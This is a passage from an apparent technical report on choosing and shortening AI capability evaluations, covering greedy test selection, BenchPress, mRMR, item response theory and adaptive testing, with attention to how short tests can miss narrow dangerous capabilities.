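With a budget of three, the odd test would be selected, because a third ordinary test has a gain of only 0.70. The odd test's rank depends on how many ordinary tests there are. If the suite had eleven, the odd test would be the second pick, and if it had thirty, the odd test would not be among the first three. Adding near-duplicates to a suite can thus push an unusual test out of the portfolio even though the unusual test still measures the same thing.

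### Unusual tests and random numbers

Suppose the evaluator instead maximises joint entropy, the total uncertainty that running the portfolio would resolve. A new test adds its conditional entropy given the tests already chosen, which increases with its residual variance. After one ordinary test, the residual variance is 1 − 0.81² = 0.34 for another ordinary test and 1 − 0.18² = 0.97 for the odd one, so the evaluator now picks the odd one.

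Maximising joint entropy can favour a test that measures nothing, even though it looks like the safer objective. If the suite included a test that returns random numbers, no other test would predict its results. Its residual variance would be 1, so an evaluator who maximises joint entropy would choose it ahead of the odd test. Maximising the total variance explained has a milder form of the same problem. The random test explains only its own variance, so its gain is 1.00, just above the odd test's 0.99.

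A better objective is the information that the portfolio gives about the repeatable parts of all the scores. The gain from a new test is then

½ log₂(residual variance / error variance)

If every real test has a reliability of 0.90, its error variance is 0.10. After the evaluator selects one ordinary test, adding another ordinary test gains 0.89 bits, while adding the odd one gains 1.64 bits. The random test's variance is all error, so its gain is zero. To use this objective, the evaluator has to know the error variance, which takes repeated runs to estimate.

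Like effective dimensionality, this objective does not depend on whether the differences between models are related to harm. An evaluator can correct for that only by weighting some tests more than others.

### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

Greedy selection never reconsiders a pick, so it can miss the best portfolio. For some objectives there is a limit to how much it can lose. The main condition is submodularity, or diminishing returns: a test adds at least as much to a small portfolio as to a larger one that contains it. If A is part of B and x is a test outside B, then

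F(A + x) − F(A) ≥ F(B + x) − F(B)

Joint entropy has diminishing returns, because seeing more results can't increase the average uncertainty about another one. Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value when the portfolio's value, F, has this property, is zero for an empty portfolio, and never falls when a test is added, and when the only limit is on the number of tests, k.

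The proof starts from the fact that adding all k tests of the best portfolio to the current one would raise F to at least the best possible value. Because of diminishing returns, the separate gains of those k tests add up to at least the gap between the current value of F and the best one, so at least one test must close at least 1/k of that gap. Greedy selection picks the test with the largest gain, so every step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the initial gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

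Information about the repeatable parts meets all the conditions if the errors on different tests are independent. Explained variance sometimes doesn't meet them. Suppose the score on one test is the sum of hacking skill and familiarity with a command-line tool, which are unrelated and vary equally, and a second test measures only familiarity with the tool. The second test explains none of the variance in hacking skill by itself. But an evaluator who already has the first test can subtract the second score from the first and recover hacking skill exactly, so the second test's gain rises from 0 to half the variance.

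The guarantee applies to F as the evaluator defined it, so a portfolio could explain 99% as much total variance as the best possible portfolio and still contain no test that detects a particular hazard. The proof also assumes that the gains are exact, but they are estimated from a limited number of models.

### Gain per dollar

When tests differ in price, picking the one with the largest gain per dollar can produce a much worse set than the budget allows. Suppose the budget is $100. One test costs $1 and has a gain of 2, and another costs $100 and has a gain of 100. The $1 test has twice the gain per dollar, but buying it leaves too little money for the other one.

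The remedy is to compare the finished portfolio with the best single test that fits the budget, and keep whichever has the higher value. Under the same conditions on F, this achieves at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best possible value. The picks made before the money ran out, plus the first test that did not fit, would together reach 63%, so either the picks or that one test must reach half of that. Repeating the greedy procedure from every possible starting set of three tests restores the 63% guarantee but takes far more computing.

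Selecting tests by information per dollar can put an expensive test behind a cheaper one that adds less information. In the twenty-test suite, the odd test adds 1.64 bits and a second ordinary test adds 0.89 bits. If the odd test costs more than about 1.8 times as much as the ordinary test, the ordinary test is selected first. Long agentic tasks and human trials can cost hundreds of times as much as a set of questions, so an evaluator may have to reserve money for them separately.

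### BenchPress

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) used greedy selection to choose whole benchmarks. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, nearly all of them tests of general capability. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs (23.3%) had a score. They then built BenchPress to predict the missing scores.

BenchPress first converts each percentage s to log(s / (100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and standardises each benchmark. It then fits

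predicted score = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where u₁ and u₂ are two numbers for the model, and v₁ and v₂ are two numbers for the benchmark. Finally, it converts the result back to the original scale. The two products make this a rank-2 method, although the offset gives each model a third number.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose rank 2 because it predicted hidden scores most accurately. They also found that two components explained more than 90% of the variance in parts of the matrix with no gaps. Those parts were small (one had seven benchmarks and 11 models), so the result on hidden scores is the stronger evidence. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing the benchmark's average.

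Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose probes, the benchmarks an evaluator would run, by repeatedly adding the benchmark that most reduced the median error over the whole matrix. The first five were GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions in many subjects), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). With those five scores, the median error was 3.93 points. When they allowed only cheap benchmarks, the five were GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (code editing), and the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME 2026, and the median error was 4.55 points.

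Greedy selection came much closer to the best possible result here than the guaranteed 63%, although the guarantee doesn't cover median error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried all 53,130 sets of five from the 25 cheap benchmarks, and the best set had a median error of 4.47, compared with 4.55 for the greedy set.

The probes are mostly reasoning and mathematics tests because models in the matrix differ most in reasoning, so a good reasoning test helps predict many other scores. Mathematics tests are also cheap. After using up the best cheap reasoning tests, the greedy procedure added more mathematics contests, which helped mainly by averaging out noise. The objective also contributed to this selection because it counts every known score equally, which gives a benchmark with scores for 60 models far more influence than one with scores for ten.

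The selection changed when Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose benchmarks to preserve the ranking of models. GPQA Diamond still came first, but the second pick was BrowseComp, in which an agent searches the web for obscure facts, and the fifth was ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen. Neither BrowseComp nor ScreenSpot-Pro was among the ten picks for minimising the median error.

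For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the other benchmark that correlated with it most strongly. The median of these best correlations was 0.97, and the lowest was 0.62, for a collection of safety tests. This is only a hint that safety-related results are harder to infer, because those tests measure how models respond to harmful requests, not dangerous capabilities. Some of the high correlations are also doubtful. One benchmark of professional work and one of web search correlated at 0.99, but that figure comes from only five models, all of them among the strongest.

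### What a median error hides

Half the errors are larger than the median of 3.93, and the median doesn't show how much larger. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculated ranges that should contain the true score 90% of the time. With about half of a model's scores known, these ranges were around 27 points wide. If BenchPress predicted 45 on a test with a capability threshold of 50, such a range would run from 31.5 to 58.5, and the developer would not know whether the model needed extra safeguards.

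The median also looks better because they counted each probe score as a prediction with zero error. Five probes could account for up to 420 of the 2,604 known scores, or 16%. In that extreme case, about 60% of the real predictions would have errors larger than 3.93. They also chose the probes and measured the error on the same matrix, and they say the result does not estimate how well those five probes would work on other data.

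The BenchPress test on newly released models comes closer to real use. It covered 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each one, BenchPress was fitted only to models released earlier, then used to predict the new model's scores from a few that were revealed. The median error for a typical model was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The revealed scores were chosen at random, so this experiment did not test the recommended probes.

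The revealed scores were again counted as having zero error, which makes the error for ten revealed scores look too low. Grok 3 Beta had 21 known scores, so with ten revealed, its median error was the smallest of the 11 real errors, reported as 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 known scores, so the zeros mattered much less, and its median error was 5.7 points. The figure of 4.83 for five revealed scores is more trustworthy, though still somewhat low.

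BenchPress predicts which of two models will score higher on a benchmark more accurately when the gap between them is large. It correctly ordered 92.1% of pairs that were at least five points apart, compared with 83.8% of all untied pairs.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that the prediction error grew when they removed a benchmark's close correlates or most of its known scores. Removing every other benchmark on the same subject made no clear difference. Scores were also harder to predict for models with no close counterpart in the matrix. A new test of a dangerous capability would often have few known scores and no close correlate, so its scores would be among the hardest to predict.

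*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares low-rank prediction with a method that also uses the text of models' answers. On 18 general tasks with 93 models and about half the scores missing, the two methods had almost the same mean error, 10.5 and 10.4 points. With only ten models and a fifth of the tasks covered, the low-rank method's error was 20.8 points and the text-based method's was 17.1. Evaluators who keep the answers as well as the scores can make better guesses about tests they haven't run, but the errors are still large for a decision about a threshold.

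Zeng and Papailiopoulos stress that a benchmark is still useful when its score can be inferred. Running it can show where a model fails, whether the model's training data included the questions, and how the model handles new kinds of data. Benchmark results also influence what developers try to improve. Ling and colleagues recommend running a benchmark directly if its score can't be predicted reliably, and checking any prediction method on models that weren't used to build it.

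### Relevance minus redundancy

Minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance selection (mRMR) is a greedy method that balances two quantities. Relevance is the mutual information between a candidate test X and a target Y, the result that the evaluator ultimately wants to know. Redundancy is the average mutual information between X and the tests already chosen. The first pick is the test with the highest relevance. After that, the evaluator picks the test with the largest value of either

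relevance − redundancy, or relevance / redundancy

In the twenty-test suite, let Y be the average of all twenty scores. An ordinary test has a relevance of 1.23 bits and the odd test has 0.05. After the first ordinary pick, the redundancy is 0.77 bits for another ordinary test and 0.02 for the odd one. The two versions of mRMR then lead to opposite choices:

| Objective | Second ordinary test | Odd test | Next pick |
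|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance explained | 1.52 | 0.99 | Ordinary |
| Joint entropy (residual variance) | 0.34 | 0.97 | Odd |
| Information about repeatable parts | 0.89 | 1.64 | Odd |
| mRMR, difference | 0.46 | 0.02 | Ordinary |
| mRMR, quotient | 1.59 | 2.02 | Odd |

All five rows use the same correlations, so whether the odd test is kept depends only on the evaluator's choice of objective. The quotient version has the same weakness as joint entropy. A test that returned random numbers would have zero redundancy, and its quotient would be infinite if its result counted towards the average.

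The choice of target, Y, affects which tests are selected as much as the formula does. The odd test has low relevance here because it makes up only one-twentieth of the average used as Y. If Y were instead whether a model had crossed the capability threshold for the hazard that the odd test measures, that test would probably be the first pick.

### Predicting a benchmark from some of its questions

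Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, used mRMR to select questions within a benchmark, with the full score as the target. They found that the quotient version worked better than the difference version, and that selecting by relevance alone did worse than also accounting for redundancy.

They predicted the full score from the chosen questions with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients so that it can work even when there are more questions than models. Their preferred version, kernel ridge regression, also uses products of pairs of answers, so it can detect when models that get two particular questions right tend to score higher than the separate effects of those questions would suggest.

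The main experiments used pass-or-fail questions from general benchmarks. In one, the mRMR method used results from 30 already-tested models (the calibration models) to choose 10% of the questions in each of seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its root-mean-square error was 1.93 points, compared with 3.54 points for the plain average of a random 10% of questions. It put about 8% of pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with about 12% for the random sample.

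Much of the improvement came from the regression, as Bowyer and colleagues found that adding kernel ridge regression to older methods of choosing questions improved them too. With only 15 calibration models, mRMR did not reliably identify the informative questions, and a method that picked a broad, representative set had lower errors. On summarising tasks with continuous scores, mRMR was not consistently better than trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the best.

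The method worked well on models from unfamiliar developers. When Bowyer and colleagues left a whole family of models out of the calibration set, the error for that family was 1.92 points, almost the same as in a comparable test without this exclusion.

mRMR's advantage over random sampling did not carry over to stronger models. When Bowyer and colleagues chose the calibration models from the weaker half of the leaderboard and tested on the top 30%, mRMR's error rose from 1.93 to 11.36 points, and it put about 24% of model pairs in the wrong order. The random sample's error rose only from 3.54 to 3.82 points, and it still got only about 12% of pairs wrong. mRMR tends to choose questions of medium difficulty for the calibration models, and a much stronger model may answer nearly all of them correctly. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets on models far better or worse than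 those used for calibration. Dangerous capability evaluations are often for models stronger than any tested before, so a random sample of questions may be the safer choice.

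## Measuring ability with a short fixed test

Bowyer and colleagues' regression predicts a benchmark score from a few answers, but it doesn't estimate how difficult each question is or how able each model is. Item response theory (IRT), which grew out of human exams, estimates both from the same score matrix. Before testing a new model, an evaluator can then work out how precisely a set of questions would measure its ability. Most of the evidence below comes from short questions about general knowledge and reasoning, with some from tests of refusal and hazardous knowledge and none from long agentic tasks.

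### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In the two-parameter model, the chance that a model with ability θ passes an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Ability, θ, has no natural zero or unit, so evaluators usually set the average ability of the calibration models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability, and the slope of the curve at θ = b is a/4.

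Suppose an item has discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 1. An average model (θ = 0) passes it 12% of the time, a model one standard deviation above average (θ = 1) passes it 50% of the time, and a model with θ = 2 passes it 88% of the time. If a were only 0.5, the 12% and 88% would become 38% and 62%, so a pass would be much weaker evidence of the model's ability.

Discrimination also determines how much each answer counts. A model's most likely ability, given its answers, depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items it passed, not on how many it passed. Suppose a test has two items, both with b = 0, one with a = 2 and the other with a = 0.5. A model that passes only the first gets an estimated ability of 0.86, and a model that passes only the second gets −0.86, although both have an accuracy of 50%. *Position* (2025) warns that people can easily misread IRT results if they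 assume that ability means the same thing as accuracy.

### Information and standard error

Suppose a model attempts n items that all have the same a and b. The fraction it passes is an estimate of P, with a variance of P(1 − P)/n. To convert an error in P into an error in θ, divide it by the slope of the curve, which is aP(1 − P). The variance of the estimated ability is therefore about

[P(1 − P)/n] / [aP(1 − P)]² = 1 / [n a²P(1 − P)]

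Each item contributes a²P(1 − P) to the denominator. This quantity is the item's information. If the items differ, their information still adds up, provided that the results are independent once ability is fixed, and

standard error = 1 / √(total information)

For the item with a = 2 and b = 1, the values are:

| Ability θ | Chance of passing | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 0 | 12% | 0.42 |
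| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The item is most informative for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. Ten such items would measure a model at θ = 1 with a standard error of 1/√10, or about 0.32. Halving that error would take forty items. For a model at θ = −1, the same ten items have a total information of only 0.7 and a standard error of about 1.2, which is larger than the spread of the calibration models' abilities.

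Guessing makes multiple-choice items less informative. A common extension adds a third parameter, c, for the chance that a model with very little ability passes anyway:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

With four answer options, c might be 0.25. The example item's information then falls from 1.0 to 0.6 at θ = 1, so the evaluator needs about 17 items instead of 10. At θ = −1, the information falls from 0.07 to 0.004 because nearly every pass is a guess.

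An item's discrimination corresponds to a test's factor loading. In the invented suite of twenty tests, the ordinary tests had a loading of 0.9 on the common factor and the odd test had 0.2. Single items with those loadings would have discriminations of about 3.5 and 0.35. Because information depends on the square of the discrimination, the item with the higher loading could provide about 100 times as much information as the other. An evaluator who ranks items by their information about general ability will therefore drop almost anything that measures a narrow hazard.

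### Building the test

An evaluator can build a short test in five steps:

1. Collect the pass-or-fail results of earlier models on every item, and find the values of a, b and θ that make those results most probable.
2. Remove items that nearly every calibration model passed, and those on which better models did no better than weaker ones. The second group often includes questions with a wrong answer key.
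3. Rank the remaining items by their information at the abilities of interest, and choose the best ones in each range of difficulty.
4. Set a minimum number of items for each topic, since the information formula takes no account of subject matter.
5. Run the chosen items on the new model, and estimate its θ while keeping a and b fixed.

Ling and colleagues point out that questions with very different texts may still test similar abilities, so Step 4 doesn't guarantee a varied test.

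The raw score on the short test is usually a poor estimate of the full score, because the chosen items may be harder or easier than the rest. Instead, the evaluator adds the actual passes to the predicted chances of passing the other items:

estimated full score = (items passed + sum of P over the items not run) / total number of items

Suppose the full test has 1,000 items, and the evaluator runs 100 fairly hard ones. The model passes 40, and its estimated ability implies that it would pass 70% of the other 900 on average. The estimated full score is (40 + 630)/1,000, or 67%.

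### Concentrating items at a threshold

Developers usually define a capability threshold in words, for example as giving a novice meaningful help towards severe harm, and use test scores as signs that a model may have reached it. If a developer has chosen a particular score on certain tasks as such a sign, an evaluator can find the ability θ at which the predicted score on those tasks equals the chosen score, and use that θ as a stand-in for the threshold.

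Suppose the ability threshold is θ = 1 and every available item has discrimination a = 2. Ten items with difficulty b = 1 give a standard error of 0.32 at the threshold. Ten items spread evenly between b = −2 and b = 2.5 give total information of 3.9 at the threshold, and a standard error of 0.51. The evaluator would need about 26 evenly spread items to match the precision of the ten items at b = 1.

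The evenly spread test measures weak models much more precisely. At θ = −1, its standard error is about 0.52, compared with 1.2 for the concentrated test. But a developer who only needs to know whether a model has crossed the threshold doesn't need that precision. A model with θ = −1 would probably fail all ten items with b = 1, which is enough to place it below the threshold.

A test that has to rank all models needs to be informative across the whole range of ability. Most published short tests have this purpose, so a safety evaluator who adopts one will probably run many items that are far too easy or too hard to help with their decision.

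### tinyBenchmarks and metabench

In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues used IRT to shorten several general benchmarks. Their largest set of results covered 395 models on the six benchmarks then in the Open LLM Leaderboard, about 29,000 items in all. They calibrated on three-quarters of the models and tested on the rest, which in one version of the experiment were the most recent models.

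tinyBenchmarks grouped items with similar properties into clusters, chose the item closest to the centre of each cluster, and weighted it by the size of the cluster, rather than simply taking the most informative items. With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, it estimated recent models' accuracy on the full benchmark to within 1.9 points on average. On a random split, the error was below 4 points for all but one of the 99 test models.

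Their final estimate is a weighted average of the score on the chosen items and the IRT prediction. The chosen items have a random error that shrinks as their number n grows, while the IRT prediction can have a bias that doesn't shrink. The share of the weight that goes to the chosen items is

bias² / (bias² + σ²/n)

where σ² is the variance of the results on single items. With a σ² of 0.2 and a typical bias of 3 points (0.03), a random sample of 100 items would get 31% of the weight and a sample of 1,000 would get 82%.

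Maia Polo and colleagues also tested 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, finance and computer code. Choosing items by their IRT properties worked almost as well as before, but choosing them directly by which models had passed them worked noticeably worse. The IRT result is mildly encouraging for safety evaluators, since a specialised model might have an unusual dangerous ability. But the experiment measured errors in estimates of overall MMLU accuracy, and such an estimate could be nearly right for a model with an alarming score in one subject.

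In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used results from more than 5,000 models on the same six benchmarks. They first cut each benchmark to 350 items by trying many random subsets. Then they fitted an IRT model with one ability per benchmark, divided the range of ability into bands and kept the most informative item in each band. The finished test has 858 items, 3% of the original 28,632. It reproduced the six separate scores with an average root-mean-square error of 1.24 points, and their overall average with an error of 0.58 points.

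The best of 10,000 random sets of the same size had an error of 0.80 points on the overall average, so choosing items by how informative they were improved the estimate by only about a fifth of a point. Much of metabench's accuracy therefore comes from having thousands of calibration models and a good regression from short scores to full ones. The test models were a random tenth of the collection, and many were probably closely related to calibration models, so the error would probably be larger for a new kind of model.

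Kipnis and colleagues doubted that 395 models gave tinyBenchmarks enough data, since it allowed up to 15 separate abilities. With 15 abilities, each item has 16 properties to estimate from about 300 passes and failures. The predictions for held-out models were still good, so poor estimates of single items may do little harm when the goal is a total score. They would matter more to an evaluator choosing ten items to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

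Later studies suggest that how much a test can be shortened depends on the benchmark. In *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a Stanford student project, Katupputhur Ramprasath chose the most informative 5% of a 565-item version of MMLU. The resulting model ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, compared with 0.78 for a random 5%. On BBQ, a test of social bias, even the most informative 20% gave a correlation of only 0.63. The project apparently used the same models to choose the items and to check the ranking, so the MMLU figure is probably too high.

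Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used a neural network to estimate the properties of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. From these estimates they built smaller benchmarks that agreed better with human preferences between models, rather than trying to reproduce the full score. If a benchmark contains many bad questions, a short test may be more useful than the full one. However, human preferences are weak evidence of what a model could do in a laboratory or on a computer network. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied that theory to eight safety benchmarks, using both fixed tests and adaptive ones, which choose each item based on the results so far.

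### A single ability

The two-parameter model assumes that only one ability matters, so two models with the same θ must have the same chance of passing any given item. A single θ can't describe the invented model B, which is weak at biology and good at attacking networks. In a test with 90 biology questions and ten network tasks, θ would mostly reflect biology. B would get a low estimate, and its successes on the network tasks would count as luck in the IRT model.

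Something like this may have happened with BBQ. The benchmark covers biases about age, gender, race and other characteristics, and Katupputhur Ramprasath suggests that these biases are separate traits. A model with two abilities fit the results better than the one-ability version on one statistical measure, but the simplest model of all did best on a stricter measure that penalises extra parameters.

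An evaluator can check for unusual models by comparing each model's results with its predicted chances of passing. B would fail easy biology questions that it should pass given its θ, and pass network tasks that it should fail. But this works only if the short test still contains some network tasks, and the ranking by information may have removed them.

### Items that fail together

The standard error formula also assumes local independence, meaning that the results on two items are related only through ability. Two questions about the same laboratory protocol would violate this assumption, because a model that misreads the protocol will probably get both wrong.

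The effect on a long test can be large. The residual of an item is the actual result minus the predicted chance of passing, and errors in the ability estimate come from the sum of the residuals. If the n residuals are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is n times the variance of one. If each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The n items are then worth only

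n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent items. For ten items with a = 2 and b = θ, a residual correlation of 0.2 reduces the information from 10 to 3.6 and raises the standard error from 0.32 to 0.53. Forty such items are worth 4.5 independent ones. However many the evaluator adds, the total never exceeds 1/ρ, or five, so the standard error never falls below 0.45.

A weak correlation between items reduces the information in a long test much more than in a short one. If the correlation ρ is 0.01, ten items provide as much information as 9.2 independent ones, but 1,000 items provide only as much as 91. This helps explain why short tests compare so well with full benchmarks, which contain much less information than their length suggests.

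In human testing, researchers often look for pairs of items with a residual correlation above 0.2. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which validates an exam for students, found two pairs whose residual correlations exceeded 0.2 in magnitude, at 0.24 and −0.23. The items stayed in the exam, partly because the two in the first pair tested different concepts.

This check works poorly with few AI models. With 70 models, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.12, so roughly 5% of item pairs would exceed 0.2 by chance. A benchmark of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, so the evaluator would have to look through more than 20,000 false alarms.

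A correlated pair may also be evidence of a second ability. Two network tasks could have correlated residuals because they use the same software, or because some models are better at attacking networks than their general ability would suggest. Dropping one task makes sense if the cause is shared software, but could hide a narrow hazard if the cause is a second ability. The evaluator has to read the tasks to tell which explanation applies.

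The steps in an agentic task can depend on each other. In AISI's 32-step network attack, for example, a model that can't complete one step may never reach the later ones, so treating the steps as 32 independent items would greatly exaggerate how precisely the attack measures ability.

### Items that change

IRT also assumes that a and b are the same for a new model as for the calibration models. If a question has leaked into a model's training data, it becomes easier for that model, and the test overestimates the model's ability. Translation can also change an item's properties, so *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits them separately for each of the 11 language versions of MGSM, a set of mathematics problems.

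An agentic task's difficulty depends partly on the settings it is run with. For example, some of AISI's cyber tasks became solvable only when AISI raised the token budget. Their difficulty parameter b is lower at the larger budget, so an evaluator who calibrated them at the smaller budget would need to recalibrate them for the larger one.

Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors if models start to fail simple questions while passing complicated ones, or if capabilities improve quickly. They recommend periodically choosing new items and refitting their properties using more recent models. This requires running all the candidate items on those models, which reduces the savings.

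### Too few calibration models

Human exams usually have thousands of test-takers and perhaps a hundred questions, while AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and a few dozen models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues used simulations to study the consequences of this difference. They took realistic item properties and abilities from six language-model benchmarks, generated artificial results from three common IRT models, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered the true values under 18,000 sets of conditions.

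Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could produce unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few AI models, or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Abilities in real collections of AI models often don't follow one, because they may form clusters or a long tail. These failures arose even though the simulated results came from item response theory (IRT) models, so the basic form of the fitted model was right. Real benchmarks are likely to be harder, because the other assumptions may also fail.

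Discrimination is especially hard to estimate from a small sample. If the ten best of 40 models happen to pass an item and the other 30 fail it, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step with infinite discrimination. Katupputhur Ramprasath obtained discriminations above 100 for some items, using between 42 and 91 models per benchmark. An item with a discrimination of 100 could have an information of 2,500, which would give a standard error of 0.02 from that item alone. No real question is that good, but an evaluator who ranked items by information would put it first. To prevent this, an evaluator can restrict discrimination to a plausible range, or give every item the same discrimination and estimate only difficulty.

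The difficulty of the hardest items is also uncertain. Suppose an evaluator has 50 calibration models whose abilities follow a bell curve, knows those abilities exactly, and knows that an item has a = 2. The standard error of b would still be about 0.65 for an item with b = 3, compared with 0.18 for an item with b = 0. This matters because a threshold for dangerous capabilities may well lie at the upper end of the scale, where few earlier models have passed any items.

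Collecting more results would help, but it's expensive for agentic tests. One evaluation on PaperBench costs about $9,500, so calibrating the benchmark on 100 models would cost about $950,000. Evaluators could save money by sharing results, but IRT requires the result for every item, not just total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing such data should be required. For dangerous capability evaluations, a table of passes and failures would be enough for calibration, so the questions could stay secret.

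### Several abilities at once

Multidimensional IRT gives each model more than one ability. With two, the chance of passing is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where a₁ and a₂ describe how much the item depends on each ability, and a larger d makes it harder. Let θ₁ be general ability and θ₂ be skill at attacking networks, and suppose a network task has a₁ = 1, a₂ = 2 and d = 2. A model with good general ability and average network skill (θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0) has a 27% chance of passing. A model like B, with θ₁ = −0.5 and θ₂ = 1.5, has a 62% chance. With only one ability, the formula could not describe B's combination of weak general results and success on network tasks.

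The formula is compensatory, meaning that enough of one ability can make up for a lack of the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by voice when the image is too noisy to show the face. In an attack on a network, however, excellent planning may not help a model that can't write a working exploit. Other versions of IRT multiply the chances of meeting each requirement, so a model with a 90% chance on planning and a 10% chance on the exploit would succeed 9% of the time.

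Every extra ability adds another property to estimate for each item and each model, so the evaluator needs more calibration models. Kipnis and colleagues kept to one ability per benchmark for this reason. The abilities also have to vary separately across the calibration models. If network skill rises in step with general ability in all of them, the evaluator can't separate the two. Adding a thousand more models of the same kind won't help, but adding a few trained specifically for hacking might. As in factor analysis, the evaluator also needs several items for each ability.

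*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, applied multidimensional item response theory (IRT) to 100 openly released models and more than 34,000 questions. Six of its 16 benchmarks test general reasoning, and the other ten come from a safety suite that mostly tests how models respond to harmful requests. The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety, without using labels for which benchmarks belonged to each.

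Keeping only 10% of the questions gave nearly the same picture of the models on these two dimensions. BenchMIRT was right 79% of the time when predicting whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly, compared with 70% for a method based on the model's average score on that benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models by their results on unseen questions. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so they are much weaker than current ones.

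The safety suite includes WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP is the closest test in the collection to a dangerous capability evaluation, although it measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. Ai2 gives models higher scores for not providing the dangerous knowledge. These scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning, so models that reasoned better tended to reveal more hazardous knowledge. Their correlation with the safety dimension was only 0.21.

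General reasoning accounts for about 79% of the variance in the WMDP scores (0.89²). The other 21% could be error, differences in how often models refuse, or real differences in hazardous knowledge. BenchMIRT has only two dimensions, so it has no separate scale for a specific skill such as virology. If a model knew far more virology than its general reasoning suggested, its correct answers would look like luck.

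## Adaptive testing and when to stop

A fixed test gives every model the same items. The evaluator learns little when a weak model fails most of them or a strong one passes most of them. Adaptive testing, which examiners have long used with people, chooses the next item based on the results so far. It needs the same item properties as a short fixed test and can be combined with a rule for stopping early. Most of the evidence comes from short questions and tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. The few studies of agents use software and office tasks, not dangerous ones.

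### The loop

The evaluator starts with a pool of items whose discrimination, a, and difficulty, b, are known from the results of the calibration models. Testing a new model then takes five steps:

1. Start with a guess about the model's ability, θ. The usual guess is a bell curve with the average and spread of the calibration models, so a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find the unused item that has the most information at the current estimate of θ.
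3. Run it and record a pass or a failure.
4. Recalculate the most probable θ from the starting guess and all the results so far.
5. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Suppose every item has a = 2 and the pool contains items of any difficulty. A model that passes, fails and then passes again would produce these estimates:

| Difficulty of item | Result | New estimate of θ | Standard error |
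|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.52 | Fail | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 0.17 | Pass | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Each new item has a difficulty equal to the latest ability estimate, where it is most informative. Once the estimate settles, each item adds nearly 1 unit of information, the maximum for an item with a = 2. The standard error falls to 0.3 after about 11 items. About five adaptive items would measure a model at θ = 1 as precisely as the ten evenly spread items in the earlier example.

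Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this loop to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They estimated item properties from the results of 102 models on six general benchmarks, then tested snapshots of six other models saved at many points during training, from near-random guessers to finished models. Later work on safety benchmarks extends their method, Fluid Benchmarking.

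Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the results held beyond the benchmark by using them to predict each snapshot's rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. With ten adaptively chosen items, the predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for ten random items scored by ordinary accuracy. Scoring the random items with IRT reduced the error to 14.1 places, so more of the improvement came from the scoring than from the choice of items. With 500 items, all three methods were off by 8.3 to 9.1 places.

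In one experiment, Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing when the standard error fell below the typical gap in ability between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Reaching that precision for the same model took about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions. On average, a test of 100 random MMLU questions contained 0.75 questions with a wrong answer key, while an adaptive test of the same length contained 0.01. Questions with a wrong key usually have low discrimination, so adaptive selection rarely picks them. For the same reason, it would tend to skip a good question about a narrow hazard, unless the evaluator set a minimum number of questions for that topic.

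### Six safety benchmarks

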